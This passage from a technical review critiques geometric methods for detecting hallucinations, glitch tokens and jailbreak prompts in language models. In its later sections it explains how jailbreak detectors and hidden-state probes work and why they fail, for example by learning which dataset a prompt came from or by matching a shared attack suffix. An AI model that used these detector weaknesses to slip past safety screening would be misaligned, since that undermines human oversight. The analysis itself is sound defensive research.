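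A geometric score may depend on the model's confidence even though it is computed from hidden states. Suppose a confidence score has an AUROC of 0.80, and a geometric score is a noisy copy of it, with a correlation of 0.7 among true answers and among false ones. If both scores are normally distributed within each group, the geometric score will have an AUROC of about 0.72. It would look like a useful detector on its own, but adding it to the confidence score would not improve detection.

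Unexpected words can raise the dimension of a text whether or not the text is false. Viswanathan and colleagues replaced words in Wikipedia articles with random ones. Replacing a tenth of the words was enough to raise the dimension, and the increase levelled off at about half.

### Length

Longer texts give an estimator more points, which can change the result even if nothing else about the text changes. In *CURVALID*, a paper on detecting jailbreaks, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated the dimension of the cloud of word vectors in each prompt. Across their datasets, this dimension had a correlation of 0.92 with prompt length and a rank correlation of 0.98. After they removed punctuation and common words such as "the", the correlation was still 0.90.

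These correlations use dataset averages, which usually correlate more strongly than values for individual prompts. The datasets also differ in ways other than length. Still, if the jailbreaks in a benchmark are longer than the harmless prompts, a score based on this dimension may mostly measure length. The problem should be smaller for long texts. Pedashenko and colleagues found that their estimates were stable for long texts but varied widely for short ones, so they excluded texts under 150 tokens.

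Answer length detects errors surprisingly well. *The Illusion of Progress* compared it with more complicated scores on three question-answering datasets, using prompts with five examples and labels from a language model judge. The table gives average AUROCs. Effective rank measures how many directions the hidden states spread over.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
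| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length across answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Effective rank beat the length of a single answer by less than 0.01 with both models. Its correlation with length was 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral, so it may have detected little besides length. EigenScore correlated even more strongly with length, at 0.83 and 0.89. Semantic entropy correlated less strongly, at 0.44 and 0.63, but it beat the best length score by only about 0.02 with each model.

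False answers in these datasets tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that starts with an error goes on to elaborate on it. Length is therefore a legitimate warning sign, but a program can count words without access to the model's hidden states. A geometric score is worth computing only if it detects false answers better than length does.

### Labels

Some labelling rules give a further advantage to any score related to length, because they can label a correct answer a hallucination for being long. ROUGE-L combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. If the reference is "James Coburn", the answer "James Coburn" scores 1, but a correct 12-word sentence that includes the name scores 2 × (2/12) / (2/12 + 1), or 0.29. This is below the 0.3 threshold used in *The Illusion of Progress*, so the rule would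 label the sentence a hallucination. With the 0.5 threshold that Yin and colleagues used, even a seven-word sentence would fail.

Effective rank, which tracks length closely, scored higher under the overlap rule than under the judge's labels. With prompts that contained no examples, its average AUROC was 0.765 for both models under the overlap rule, but 0.638 for Llama and 0.611 for Mistral under the judge's labels. Repeating the content of Mistral's answers to one dataset four times raised the AUROC under the overlap rule from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no new claims.

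Valjakka and colleagues compared several labelling rules with their own labels. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Two people labelling the same answers had a kappa of 0.81. For ROUGE-L, kappa was at most 0.48, even with the threshold that best fitted the human labels. That threshold was between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5.

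A strict entailment test did even worse, with a kappa of 0.05 or less. Almost all its mistakes came from labelling true answers false because they contained details missing from the reference. This is another reason to doubt the entailment check on Yin and colleagues' LID results.

Language model judges can make the same mistake. When Valjakka and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge answers by their faithfulness to the reference, it labelled 144 of Mistral's 147 true answers as hallucinations, and its kappa was 0.02. With a prompt that counted only contradictions and false claims, its kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well with either prompt, so the effect of the wording depends on the judge. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking automatic labels against a small set of human ones.

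### A fair test

To test whether geometry helps predict errors beyond what confidence already predicts, researchers should use the model's own answers, all in the same format. They should label these answers for factual correctness and check a sample of the labels by hand. They should label refusals separately, because a detector that recognizes refusals would otherwise appear to detect errors.

The best way to hold the topic fixed is to compare true and false answers to the same question. If a model answers the sotorasib question correctly seven times and wrongly three times, researchers can test whether the wrong answers have higher geometric scores than the right ones. Semantic entropy has only one value for all ten answers, so the confidence baseline must be a score for individual answers, such as perplexity. This comparison leaves out questions that the model always gets wrong, but researchers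 can match those with questions on the same topic that it always gets right.

Researchers should also match true and false answers by length. For scores based on token clouds, they can cut all the texts to the same number of tokens, as Viswanathan and colleagues did.

The main comparison is between two predictors of error. One uses only confidence and length:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ · surprisal + b₂ · semantic entropy + b₃ · length

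Here p is the probability that the answer is false, and researchers fit the weights b₀ to b₃ to labelled answers. The other predictor adds a term for the geometric score, b₄ · geometry. Researchers should fit both predictors on some domains, such as trivia and history, and test them on others, such as medicine. They must also use only the training domains to choose the layer, the number of neighbours and whether high or low scores count as a warning. The result of interest is the difference in AUROC between the two predictors on the new domains. To estimate its margin of error, researchers should resample whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent.

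The predictor without geometry should be as strong as possible, so it should allow for a curved relationship between surprisal and the risk of error. If the risk rises steeply at first and then levels off as surprisal increases, a straight-line term will miss part of the pattern. A geometric score that correlates with surprisal could then improve the prediction just by capturing what that term missed.

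Even a real gain from adding geometry to semantic entropy might come from measuring the same uncertainty twice, since two noisy measurements are usually better than one. Researchers can check this by replacing geometry with another confidence score, such as P(True), and seeing whether it helps as much. They should also report the gain separately for questions where all the sampled answers agree, because semantic entropy doesn't help there.

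## Can a question's embedding forecast a hallucination?

Most of the scores described so far need the model's answer. A forecast would use the question's embedding alone, which can work only if models tend to fail on questions from particular regions of the embedding space.

### A test on 449 questions

Cassim, Yun and Perez tested this idea directly in a student course project, *When the Manifold Bends, the Model Lies?*, using 449 questions generated from templates. Of these, 98 were factual ("What is the capital of France?"), 120 asked about things that don't exist ("Who is the CEO of FizzCorp?"), 30 were impossible to answer, 120 were ambiguous and 81 were borderline cases about obscure or changing facts.

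Ten models answered every question. Three of them (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick) also judged the answers, and an answer counted as a hallucination if at least two of the three labeled it as presenting invented facts as true. By this rule, 309 of the 4,490 answers were hallucinations. The rate ranged from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

Cassim and colleagues used an OpenAI encoder to turn each question into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. They computed four features from each embedding's position among the others, then fitted a logistic regression to predict hallucinations from those features.

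| Feature | Measurement | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | Distance to the average embedding of all the questions | −3.62 | 0.001 |
| Curvature | Share of the variation among the 30 nearest neighbours that a flat surface does not explain | −1.21 | below 0.001 |
| Density | Average distance to the 10 nearest neighbours | −0.15 | 0.48 |
| LID | TwoNN, from the two nearest neighbours | 0.00 | 0.98 |

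A negative coefficient means that higher values went with fewer hallucinations. Density and LID had no detectable effect overall. But among factual questions alone, the average LID was 122.6 for hallucinated answers and 18.3 for correct ones.

A predictor that used only the question's category had an AUROC of 0.955, and adding geometry raised it to 0.971. Cassim and colleagues also built an early-warning system that used only the four features. It caught 88.7% of the hallucinations by flagging the riskiest 30% of cases.

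### Category and position

The gain of 0.016 is about the same size as the variation between rounds of cross-validation (±0.015), so geometry may have added very little beyond category. Geometry's success when used alone may also come from category. Questions from one template differ by only a few words, so their embeddings are similar. For example, the hardest questions included "Explain the Law of Digital Convergence in engineering" and "Explain the Principle of Temporal Efficiency in engineering", which appear to share a template. If each template belongs to one category, a question's position largely indicates its category.

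The category results show how much of the prediction this could explain. Cassim and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 85.8% for questions about nonexistent things. This is probably the share of questions on which at least one model hallucinated, since it matches 103 of the 120 questions. It can't be the share of answers, because 85.8% of the 1,200 answers would be 1,030, and there were only 309 hallucinations in total. On the same reading, at least one model hallucinated on 10 of the 30 impossible questions. The regression used 3,680 answers, which is ten for each question outside the borderline category. If no factual or ambiguous questions caused a hallucination, category alone would have an AUROC of 0.960. If two factual questions did, the AUROC would be 0.955, which is the reported figure.

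A rule that flagged every question about a nonexistent thing would therefore flag 33% of these questions and catch about 90% of those that caused hallucinations. This nearly matches the early-warning system's result. In practice the category would not be available in advance, so a score that recovered it could still be useful. But users don't write questions from these templates, so the test should hold out whole templates. It should also include a classifier trained directly on the embeddings. Such a classifier did better than neighbourhood features when Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict unsafe answers.

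Results within a single category are more informative. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had an AUROC of 0.929 for questions about nonexistent things and 0.500, no better than chance, for impossible questions. Elsewhere in their paper, however, Cassim and colleagues attribute the 0.929 to impossible questions. If the higher figure belongs to nonexistent things, geometry distinguished questions that fooled at least one model from those that fooled none. But templates also vary within a category, so the forest may have learned which templates fool models.

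### Problems with the measurements

All ten answers to a question share the same four features, so they are not ten independent cases. If the models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a coefficient grows by a factor of about 1 + 9ρ. Cassim and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.32 between models' errors, which gives a factor of roughly 3.9 and nearly doubles the standard errors. The coefficient for distance from the centre then falls from 3.3 standard errors below zero to 1.7, and the one for curvature falls from 3.8 to 1.9. Neither reaches the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

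The early-warning system may have the same problem. Its figures are consistent with a test set of 1,104 answers (30% of the 3,680) that included 62 hallucinations. If the researchers split the answers at random, nearly every question in the test also had answers in the training data.

The LID estimates are very noisy because each is computed as 1/ln μ from a single TwoNN ratio μ. The estimate is 18 if the second neighbour is 5.6% farther away than the first, and 123 if it is 0.8% farther. Even if the true dimension were 18 everywhere, about one estimate in seven would exceed 123. Templates make near-ties in distance more likely, because a question can have two neighbours that each differ from it by one word. The large gap for factual questions may therefore come from a few near-ties, perhaps on as few as two questions. The noise also weakens the negative result, since it would make a real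 effect of dimension hard to detect.

The results for distance from the centre count against Cassim and colleagues' explanation that models hallucinate on outliers. The regression coefficient is negative, so models tended to hallucinate less on questions farther from the centre. The simple correlation was also negative with all three encoders they tried (−0.12, −0.05 and −0.11). They describe the ten hardest questions as far from the centre, at an average distance of 0.67, but these could be exceptions to the trend. The location of the centre also depends on the mix of questions, more than a quarter of which were about nonexistent things, so a different mix would change every score.

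The reported 97.3% reduction in the odds of hallucination is for a one-unit increase in a question's distance from the centre. The hardest questions are less than one unit from the centre. An increase of 0.1 would reduce the odds by 30%.

The curvature result is also puzzling, because models hallucinated more where the space seemed flat. Cassim and colleagues suggest that flat regions lie between well-learned concepts, so models extrapolate there with too much confidence. More simply, their measure may reflect dimension. If neighbours vary in many directions, a surface with only a few dimensions leaves much of the variation unexplained, even if the neighbourhood is flat. Questions from one template vary in few directions, so they would look flat. Curvature alone had almost no correlation with hallucination in the main encoder (−0.005).

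The labels also need a better check. Cassim and colleagues report that a human annotator agreed with the judges on 90% of a random sample, but they give the count as 40 of 50, which is 80%. A random sample of 50 answers would include only three or four hallucinations, so even perfect agreement would be weak evidence of how well the judges recognized them.

### Clusters and kinds of hallucination

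Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, proposes a more detailed link between position and failure, using input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before any layer processes them. Korun divided these into 40 clusters in each of 11 small models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and described three kinds of hallucination. When the context is weak, the output drifts towards common words near the centre. If the context is misleading, it settles in the wrong cluster. When a question combines ideas that never occurred together in training, the output falls where there are no clusters.

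Korun computed three statistics to check that the embeddings have the structure this account requires:

- Cohesion measures how much more similar tokens are to the centre of their own cluster than to the centres of other clusters. It was positive in all 11 models.
- Polarity measures how far apart opposites such as "hot" and "cold" lie within a cluster, relative to the cluster's size. It was above 0.5 in all 11.
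- The radial gradient measures whether the relationship between a vector's length and its word's rarity is curved. It was significant in nine.

The cohesion result is weak evidence of real clusters, because the clustering program assigns each token to the nearest centre. Cohesion would therefore tend to be positive even if the tokens had no real cluster structure.

ALBERT and MiniLM were the two models without a significant radial gradient. Korun predicts that they will be especially prone to drifting towards common words, but does not test this or any other prediction about hallucination. Input embeddings alone could not test such predictions, because they do not change with the question.

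In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) then looked for the three types in text from the smallest GPT-2 model, using 15 prompts designed to cause each type. The prompts were weak (e.g. "The"), ambiguous (e.g. "The bank announced record levels of") or unfamiliar (e.g. "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene"). A rule based on the predicted geometry matched 29.5% of the generated tokens to the intended type using input embeddings, and 18.5% using final hidden states. Random guessing among the three types would match about 33%, though the rule left many tokens unclassified.

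The most consistent difference between prompt types was the length of the hidden states. They were shortest for unfamiliar prompts in 19 of 20 runs, averaging 237, compared with 244 and 246 for the other two types. However, the unfamiliar prompts contained rare or invented words, which might shorten the hidden states whether or not the model then wrote something false. Nobody labelled the outputs as true or false. In one example, GPT-2 continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which is a sensible choice.

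Korun also found that treating the tokens of one text as independent cases made differences in direction between hidden states appear significant 4 to 16 times as often as counting each prompt once. Counting ten models' answers to one question as ten separate cases is the same mistake.

Another apparent effect mostly disappeared when more prompts were used. In *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), Korun rescaled the hidden states so that they varied equally in every direction. With 15 prompts of each type, the strongest effect was significant in 65% of runs after correction for multiple tests. With 30 prompts, this fell to 5%. Repeating an experiment with new random seeds cannot reveal this problem if every run uses the same prompts. A different measure, similarity to the nearest cluster centre, separated ambiguous prompts from unfamiliar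 ones in 40% of runs. The prediction about ALBERT and MiniLM remains untested.

### Under-trained tokens

The evidence that embeddings can forecast failure is much stronger for individual tokens. Developers usually choose a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often from different data, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. This under-training is a common cause of glitch tokens, which models cannot repeat correctly.

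Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find under-trained tokens, which a model saw rarely or never in training, without the training data. In many models, training text changes a token's input vector only if the text contains that token. Training may also shrink all the vectors slightly at each step. An unused token's input vector therefore keeps its small initial length or shrinks towards zero. In the matrix that produces the next-token scores, training pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction, because none of them is ever the right prediction. Land and Bartolo therefore look for tokens with short input vectors, or for tokens whose output vectors have a small cosine distance from the average output vector of tokens known to be unused.

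They checked these scores on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that they correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training. This supports the link between sparse training data and geometry for tokens, though the link is hard to test for whole questions.

The scores also predicted which tokens a model would fail to repeat. Land and Bartolo prompted OLMo to repeat each of 49,575 tokens and counted a failure if the model never gave the token a probability of at least 1%. OLMo failed on 191 tokens, 175 of which were among the 993 with the most suspicious scores. The failure rate was 18% among those 993 tokens and 0.03% among the rest. In the other models they examined, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed failures for 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025) later used a similar method to compare tokenizers, adding dummy tokens that never occur in training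 and looking for real tokens with similar vectors.

Here too, the model's confidence is a strong alternative to embedding geometry as a predictor. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) search for tokens that the model is uncertain about when it tries to repeat them, as measured by the entropy of its predictions. Across ten models, their method found an average of 980 glitch tokens in its first 2,000 candidates, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's embedding method. The embedding method did slightly better on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 1,893 to 1,839. However, Wu and colleagues also use embeddings to choose which tokens to try next, so the comparison doesn't fully separate confidence from geometry.

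Replacing a glitch token gives more direct evidence that the token itself is at fault. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition, which counts a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In ten models, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary met this definition. For each glitch token, they searched for a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text. One model described "fortawesome", an icon library, as a fort-building game until they split the name into different tokens.

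This method repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average, without changing the text or the model. Some of the improvement may come from shorter pieces, which make spelling and counting easier. But accuracy also rose from 44% to 69% on questions about entities whose names contain glitch tokens, so some factual errors depend on how the model represents a particular token.

Glitch tokens can account for only a small part of hallucination, because models also give false answers to questions made up entirely of common words. Glitch tokens also vary between models, so a separate encoder would be a poor way to find them. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the Llama 2 models shared only about a third of their glitch tokens.

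Encoders have anomalous tokens of their own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found 868 "sticky" tokens in 40 encoders. Adding one of these tokens to a sentence several times pulls the sentence's similarity to other sentences towards a typical value, regardless of meaning. Cassim and colleagues appear to have used one of the affected encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2. A question's position can thus reflect a flaw in the encoder unrelated to the model under test.

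### Is the space of tokens smooth?

Many geometric methods rely on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that data lie close to a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on the input embeddings of four models in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a given radius and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius. The slope is the dimension, as in the growth-rate formula for LID. On a gently curved surface, the slope should stay constant at small radii, so a significant change in slope is evidence against the hypothesis.

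Robinson and colleagues found such changes at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia, 40 in Mistral and 33 in Llemma. These tokens make up only about 0.1% of each vocabulary, but a single real exception is enough to refute a claim about the whole space. The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens. At small radii in Mistral, it was 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter. They also tested a looser structure, in which the dimension may fall as the radius grows but may not rise. Only Pythia showed no violations.

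A change in slope makes LID depend on the number of neighbours, as in the lollipop example. A smooth but tightly curved surface could also fail the test, so a change in slope doesn't prove that the surface has a sharp point or a fold.

Robinson and colleagues go further and argue that prompts containing irregular tokens will tend to get unstable answers. They prove that, under certain conditions, a typical transformer (the kind of network used in these models) carries the irregularities of its input space through to its output. One condition is that the output have more than 2wd/ℓ tokens but no more than w, where w is the number of tokens in the prompt, ℓ is the number of numbers in each vector, and d is the dimension of a surface that contains the token space. For Mistral, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and d is about 48, so the output needs at least 97 tokens.

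The theorem concerns the shape of the output space and gives no estimate of how much the answers would vary. It also applies to typical transformers, and a trained model may be an exception. Even if the answers did vary, they could all be correct, as when a model phrases the same fact in several ways. Robinson and colleagues leave it to future work to test how irregular tokens affect the variability of answers.

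## Do jailbreak prompts stand out geometrically?

If jailbreak prompts differed from ordinary ones in local dimension or density, a program could reject them before the model answered. Two studies report geometric detectors that separate attacks from harmless prompts with about 90% accuracy or better. But all of the attacks in the first study, and at least some in the second, came from different collections than the harmless prompts, so a detector could do well just by recognizing the collection. Detectors that use hidden states directly have the same problem, and recent tests show that they do much worse on collections missing from their training data.

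### How CurvaLID works

CurvaLID, the detector that Yung and colleagues developed, examines a prompt without running the model it protects. It has five steps.

1. A separate encoder, RoBERTa, turns each word of the prompt into a vector.
2. A small convolutional network learns to tell which of four datasets a harmless prompt came from. The datasets are Orca (instructions), MMLU (exam questions), AlpacaEval (requests to an assistant) and TruthfulQA.
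3. The program passes every prompt, harmless or not, through this network. The second-to-last layer gives one vector of 128 numbers for the whole prompt, and the program estimates the LID around that vector. Yung and colleagues call this PromptLID.
4. The network's two convolutional layers each give a sequence of vectors that follows the order of the words. The program measures how sharply each sequence bends and averages the result over the prompt.
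5. A second small network, trained on labelled attacks and harmless prompts, classifies each prompt from these three numbers.

The measure of bending in step 4 is called TextCurv. For two successive vectors u and v with an angle θ between them, in radians, it is

TextCurv = θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖)

If u and v are at right angles and both have length 2, θ is 1.57, the denominator is 1, and TextCurv is 1.57. If both lengths double, TextCurv doubles to 3.14 although the angle has not changed. A high TextCurv can therefore come from long vectors as well as from sharp turns. Ordinary curvature instead decreases when a curve is enlarged, because it measures the turn per unit of distance. Yung and colleagues chose their version because longer word vectors tend to carry more meaning.

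### An error in the LID formula

The formula that Yung and colleagues print for PromptLID amounts to

PromptLID = k · r̄ / (rₖ − r̄)

This is the method-of-moments formula given earlier, multiplied by k, the number of neighbours. Yung and colleagues cite the method of moments as their source, but that method does not include the factor of k.

The extra factor probably comes from a clash of notation. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, give a general formula in which k is the order of the moment, not the number of neighbours:

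LID = k · μₖ / (wᵏ − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average of the distances each raised to the power k, and w is the largest distance. With k = 1 this is the usual formula, and with k = 2 it uses squared distances. Both estimate the same dimension. For point A in the earlier worked example, whose neighbours are at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, they give 3.4 and 3.5, while the printed PromptLID formula gives 13.8.

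The error probably did not affect the results, because the pseudocode in the same paper leaves the factor out. The reported values also fit the pseudocode better. With 20 neighbours, for example, the printed formula could give harmless prompts their average score of 3.5 only if the mean distance were 15% of the distance to the twentieth neighbour. Even if the factor was used, it is constant and would not change the ranking of the prompts.

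### What CurvaLID detected

Yung and colleagues used 1,200 harmless prompts and 1,319 attacks from four collections. SAP and DAN contain fluent prompts designed to make a model misbehave, often through role play. GCG prompts are harmful requests followed by a computer-generated string of near-gibberish. MathAttack contains math problems reworded so that models get them wrong, so its prompts are not jailbreaks in the usual sense.

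The average PromptLID was 19.5 for attacks and 3.5 for harmless prompts. CurvaLID classified 99.2% of the prompts correctly, including every attack and 98.4% of the harmless prompts. PromptLID alone reached 95.8%, compared with 78.3% for TextCurv from either layer. For TextCurv from both layers together, the paper gives an overall accuracy of 77.7%. This must be a mistake, because the accuracies it gives for harmless prompts (96.0%) and attacks (88.4%) are both higher.

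To test whether the method needs examples of attacks, Yung and colleagues replaced its final classifier with each of two standard outlier detectors trained only on harmless prompts. Both classified about 91% of prompts correctly. One missed 16% of the attacks and flagged 5% of the harmless prompts, while the other missed 10% and flagged 9%. The geometric features therefore help detect attacks even without labelled examples, but the error rate is more than ten times that of the original classifier.

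Measuring LID word by word was much less successful. Yung and colleagues treated each word of a prompt as a point, looked for its neighbours among the prompt's other words, and averaged the LIDs. Most datasets averaged around 10, whether or not they contained attacks. The nearest neighbours were mostly commas, full stops and words such as "the", "to" and "of", which reveal little about what a prompt asks for. The estimates were also unstable, with standard deviations of 105 for AlpacaEval and 245 for DAN.

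Removing punctuation and common words brought every standard deviation below 2.3. The averages then ranged from 3.9 to 6.1 for the harmless datasets and from 4.1 to 7.3 for the attacks. Three of the four attack collections averaged higher than any harmless one, but Yung and colleagues judged that the values for individual prompts overlapped too much to be used for detecting attacks.

### Attacks or unfamiliar datasets?

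PromptLID may be low for harmless prompts partly because the first network was trained to sort them into four groups. A classifier of this kind tends to pull the members of each group together, and points in a few tight groups vary in few directions. The network wasn't trained on attacks or on harmless prompts from a fifth dataset, so both might have a high LID.

The curvature results also suggest that training creates much of the difference. In the original word vectors, average TextCurv was 4.91 for harmless prompts and 5.42 for attacks, a gap of 10%. The gap was 41% after the network's first convolutional layer and 37% after the second.

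An experiment by Yung and colleagues tests this explanation. They trained CurvaLID with only Orca and MMLU as harmless data, then tested it on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. It still caught every attack, but the share of harmless prompts it flagged rose from 1.6% to 5.9%, and to 8.1% for TruthfulQA. An unfamiliar source therefore makes a false alarm more likely, but most harmless prompts from the new datasets still passed, so CurvaLID must be using something more specific than unfamiliarity.

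The detector could still be responding to something other than the attack. Yung and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.4% on harmful prompts in nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. The harmless prompts in this test came from the same four English datasets, so a program that flagged everything not written in English would have been at least as accurate.

Topic is another possible explanation. In the word-level analysis, the most common neighbours in MathAttack included "apples", "money" and "sold", while those in the MMLU sample included "mortgage", "contract" and "deed". A detector could separate arithmetic from property law without detecting the rewording. Running CurvaLID on the original mathematics problems would show whether it responds to the topic or the rewording.

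The GCG prompts were easy to recognize for a different reason. All 349 ended in the same string, so a detector trained on some of them could recognize the rest by that string alone. CurvaLID also averaged 98.6% accuracy on several other kinds of attack, but each of those tests again compared attacks with prompts from the four harmless datasets.

Yung and colleagues checked for an effect of prompt length. When they dropped every harmless prompt shorter than the median, accuracy barely changed, at 99.0%. However, the median was only 106 characters, or about 20 words, and DAN prompts often run to hundreds of words. The remaining harmless prompts could still have been much shorter than many of the attacks.

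The paper also doesn't compare CurvaLID with a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. Such a filter takes little compute and should easily catch near-gibberish strings like those in GCG. It should be much less useful against SAP and DAN, whose prompts are mostly ordinary English. If CurvaLID could separate those prompts from harmless ones of the same length and style, it would catch attacks that a perplexity filter would probably miss. The paper instead compares CurvaLID with seven other defences, using figures from the papers that introduced them. Those papers used their own selections of attacks, so the comparison cannot establish which defence is best.

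### A profile of dimension across layers

Viswanathan and colleagues use the model's hidden states instead of a separate encoder. They run a prompt through Llama 3 8B, treat its tokens as a cloud of points, and estimate the cloud's intrinsic dimension (ID) at every layer, which gives about 30 numbers per prompt. They then train a logistic regression on labelled examples to identify malicious prompts from these numbers.

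They tested this on three public collections, which they call Malicious, Jailbreak and Attack. They kept only prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, long enough for a reliable estimate, and used up to 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless prompts from each collection. They trained the classifier on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

For comparison, they ran two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which are language models trained to recognize unsafe text. They also built a classifier from the model's uncertainty. It uses the Tuned Lens to read a provisional next-token prediction from each layer, computes the entropy of that prediction, and averages it over the prompt's tokens. This gives one number per layer, so its input is similar in size to the geometric classifier's. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

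| Collection | ID across layers | Entropy across layers | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The ID classifier beat both guard models by a wide margin, but it had the advantage of training on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. The guard models applied general rules about unsafe content and had not been tuned for these prompts.

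Entropy is the more informative comparison with ID because both classifiers learned from the same labels. Entropy did slightly better than ID on Malicious and clearly better on Attack, but far worse on Jailbreak. The paper's text reports 90 to 95% for entropy, which does not match the 0.65 in its table.

The regression can weight some layers positively and others negatively, so it needs only a consistent difference in the shape of the profile to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The results therefore do not show that malicious prompts have a higher dimension. Accuracy on Attack passed about 85% by the middle layers, so a system could in principle stop a suspicious prompt before the model finishes processing it.

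### Shorter prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the test on shorter prompts, which are more typical of messages to a chatbot, with the following accuracies.

| Collection and score | 100–200 tokens | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | 500–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, ID | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Malicious, entropy | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreak, ID | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | – |
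| Jailbreak, entropy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 | – |
| Attack, ID | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Attack, entropy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Entropy did better in 12 of the 14 comparisons, including all of those below 500 tokens. On Jailbreak, ID had led by 0.27 among the long prompts, but it trailed by 0.25 to 0.34 among the shorter ones.

ID should do worse on short prompts because the estimator has fewer points. That does not explain why entropy's score fell from 0.98 at 400 to 500 tokens to 0.65 in the main test, where it was averaged over more tokens. The long prompts in this collection may have come from different sources than the short ones. ID outperformed entropy by a large margin in only one collection and one range of lengths, so the result needs to be repeated elsewhere.

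The similar results on the other two collections are less surprising, since the ID of a token cloud tends to rise with the model's surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues call ID and entropy complementary, but they do not report a classifier that uses both, which would show whether ID adds any information beyond entropy.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a more recent entropy method that needs no training. It scores a prompt by how entropy changes from one token to the next at a few chosen layers, for instance whether it keeps rising or falling. A geometric score that needs labelled attacks would have to beat both this kind of score and the trained version.

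### Documents and instructions

A more basic problem with the Attack collection is that its malicious and harmless texts are different kinds of writing. Its source contained only jailbreaks, so Viswanathan and colleagues took the harmless texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other documents. The malicious texts tell a chatbot what to do, whereas most texts in the Pile are not addressed to a chatbot. Dimension varies with the kind of writing even among harmless texts, so a classifier could score well here by distinguishing instructions from documents. The same applies to the entropy classifier, which did even better.

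Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the classifier on one collection and tested it on the others, using only the first 15 layers. They say the ID classifier transferred well, especially when trained on Malicious or Attack. This is better evidence than a test within one collection, because a quirk of one source should not help on another. The evidence would be stronger if they had checked the collections for shared prompts, since public jailbreak sets often overlap.

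### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers have run much larger tests of this kind on probes trained on hidden states. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model reads. Fomin trained the probes on Llama 3.1 8B's final-layer hidden state at the end of the user's message.

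When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others. In three other models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

Despite an AUROC of 0.912, performance varied widely between datasets. With a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one harmless dataset and 17% of the emails in another. Results also varied by model, and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B missed every attack in InjecAgent.

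Across all the left-out datasets, the Llama probe caught 71% of jailbreaks and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. If 10 of 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, it would catch about seven and raise about 680 false alarms.

Fomin attributes the drop in accuracy to probes learning to recognize datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same hidden states 89% of the time. Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to give the right label. This can explain only part of the drop, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contained a real mixture of the two.

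The same effect can affect scores based on neighbours. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.75 for prompts from the same dataset and 0.66 for prompts from different ones. If the reference set includes a prompt's own dataset, the prompt's nearest neighbours will therefore often come from that dataset, and their distances will partly reflect how uniform it is.

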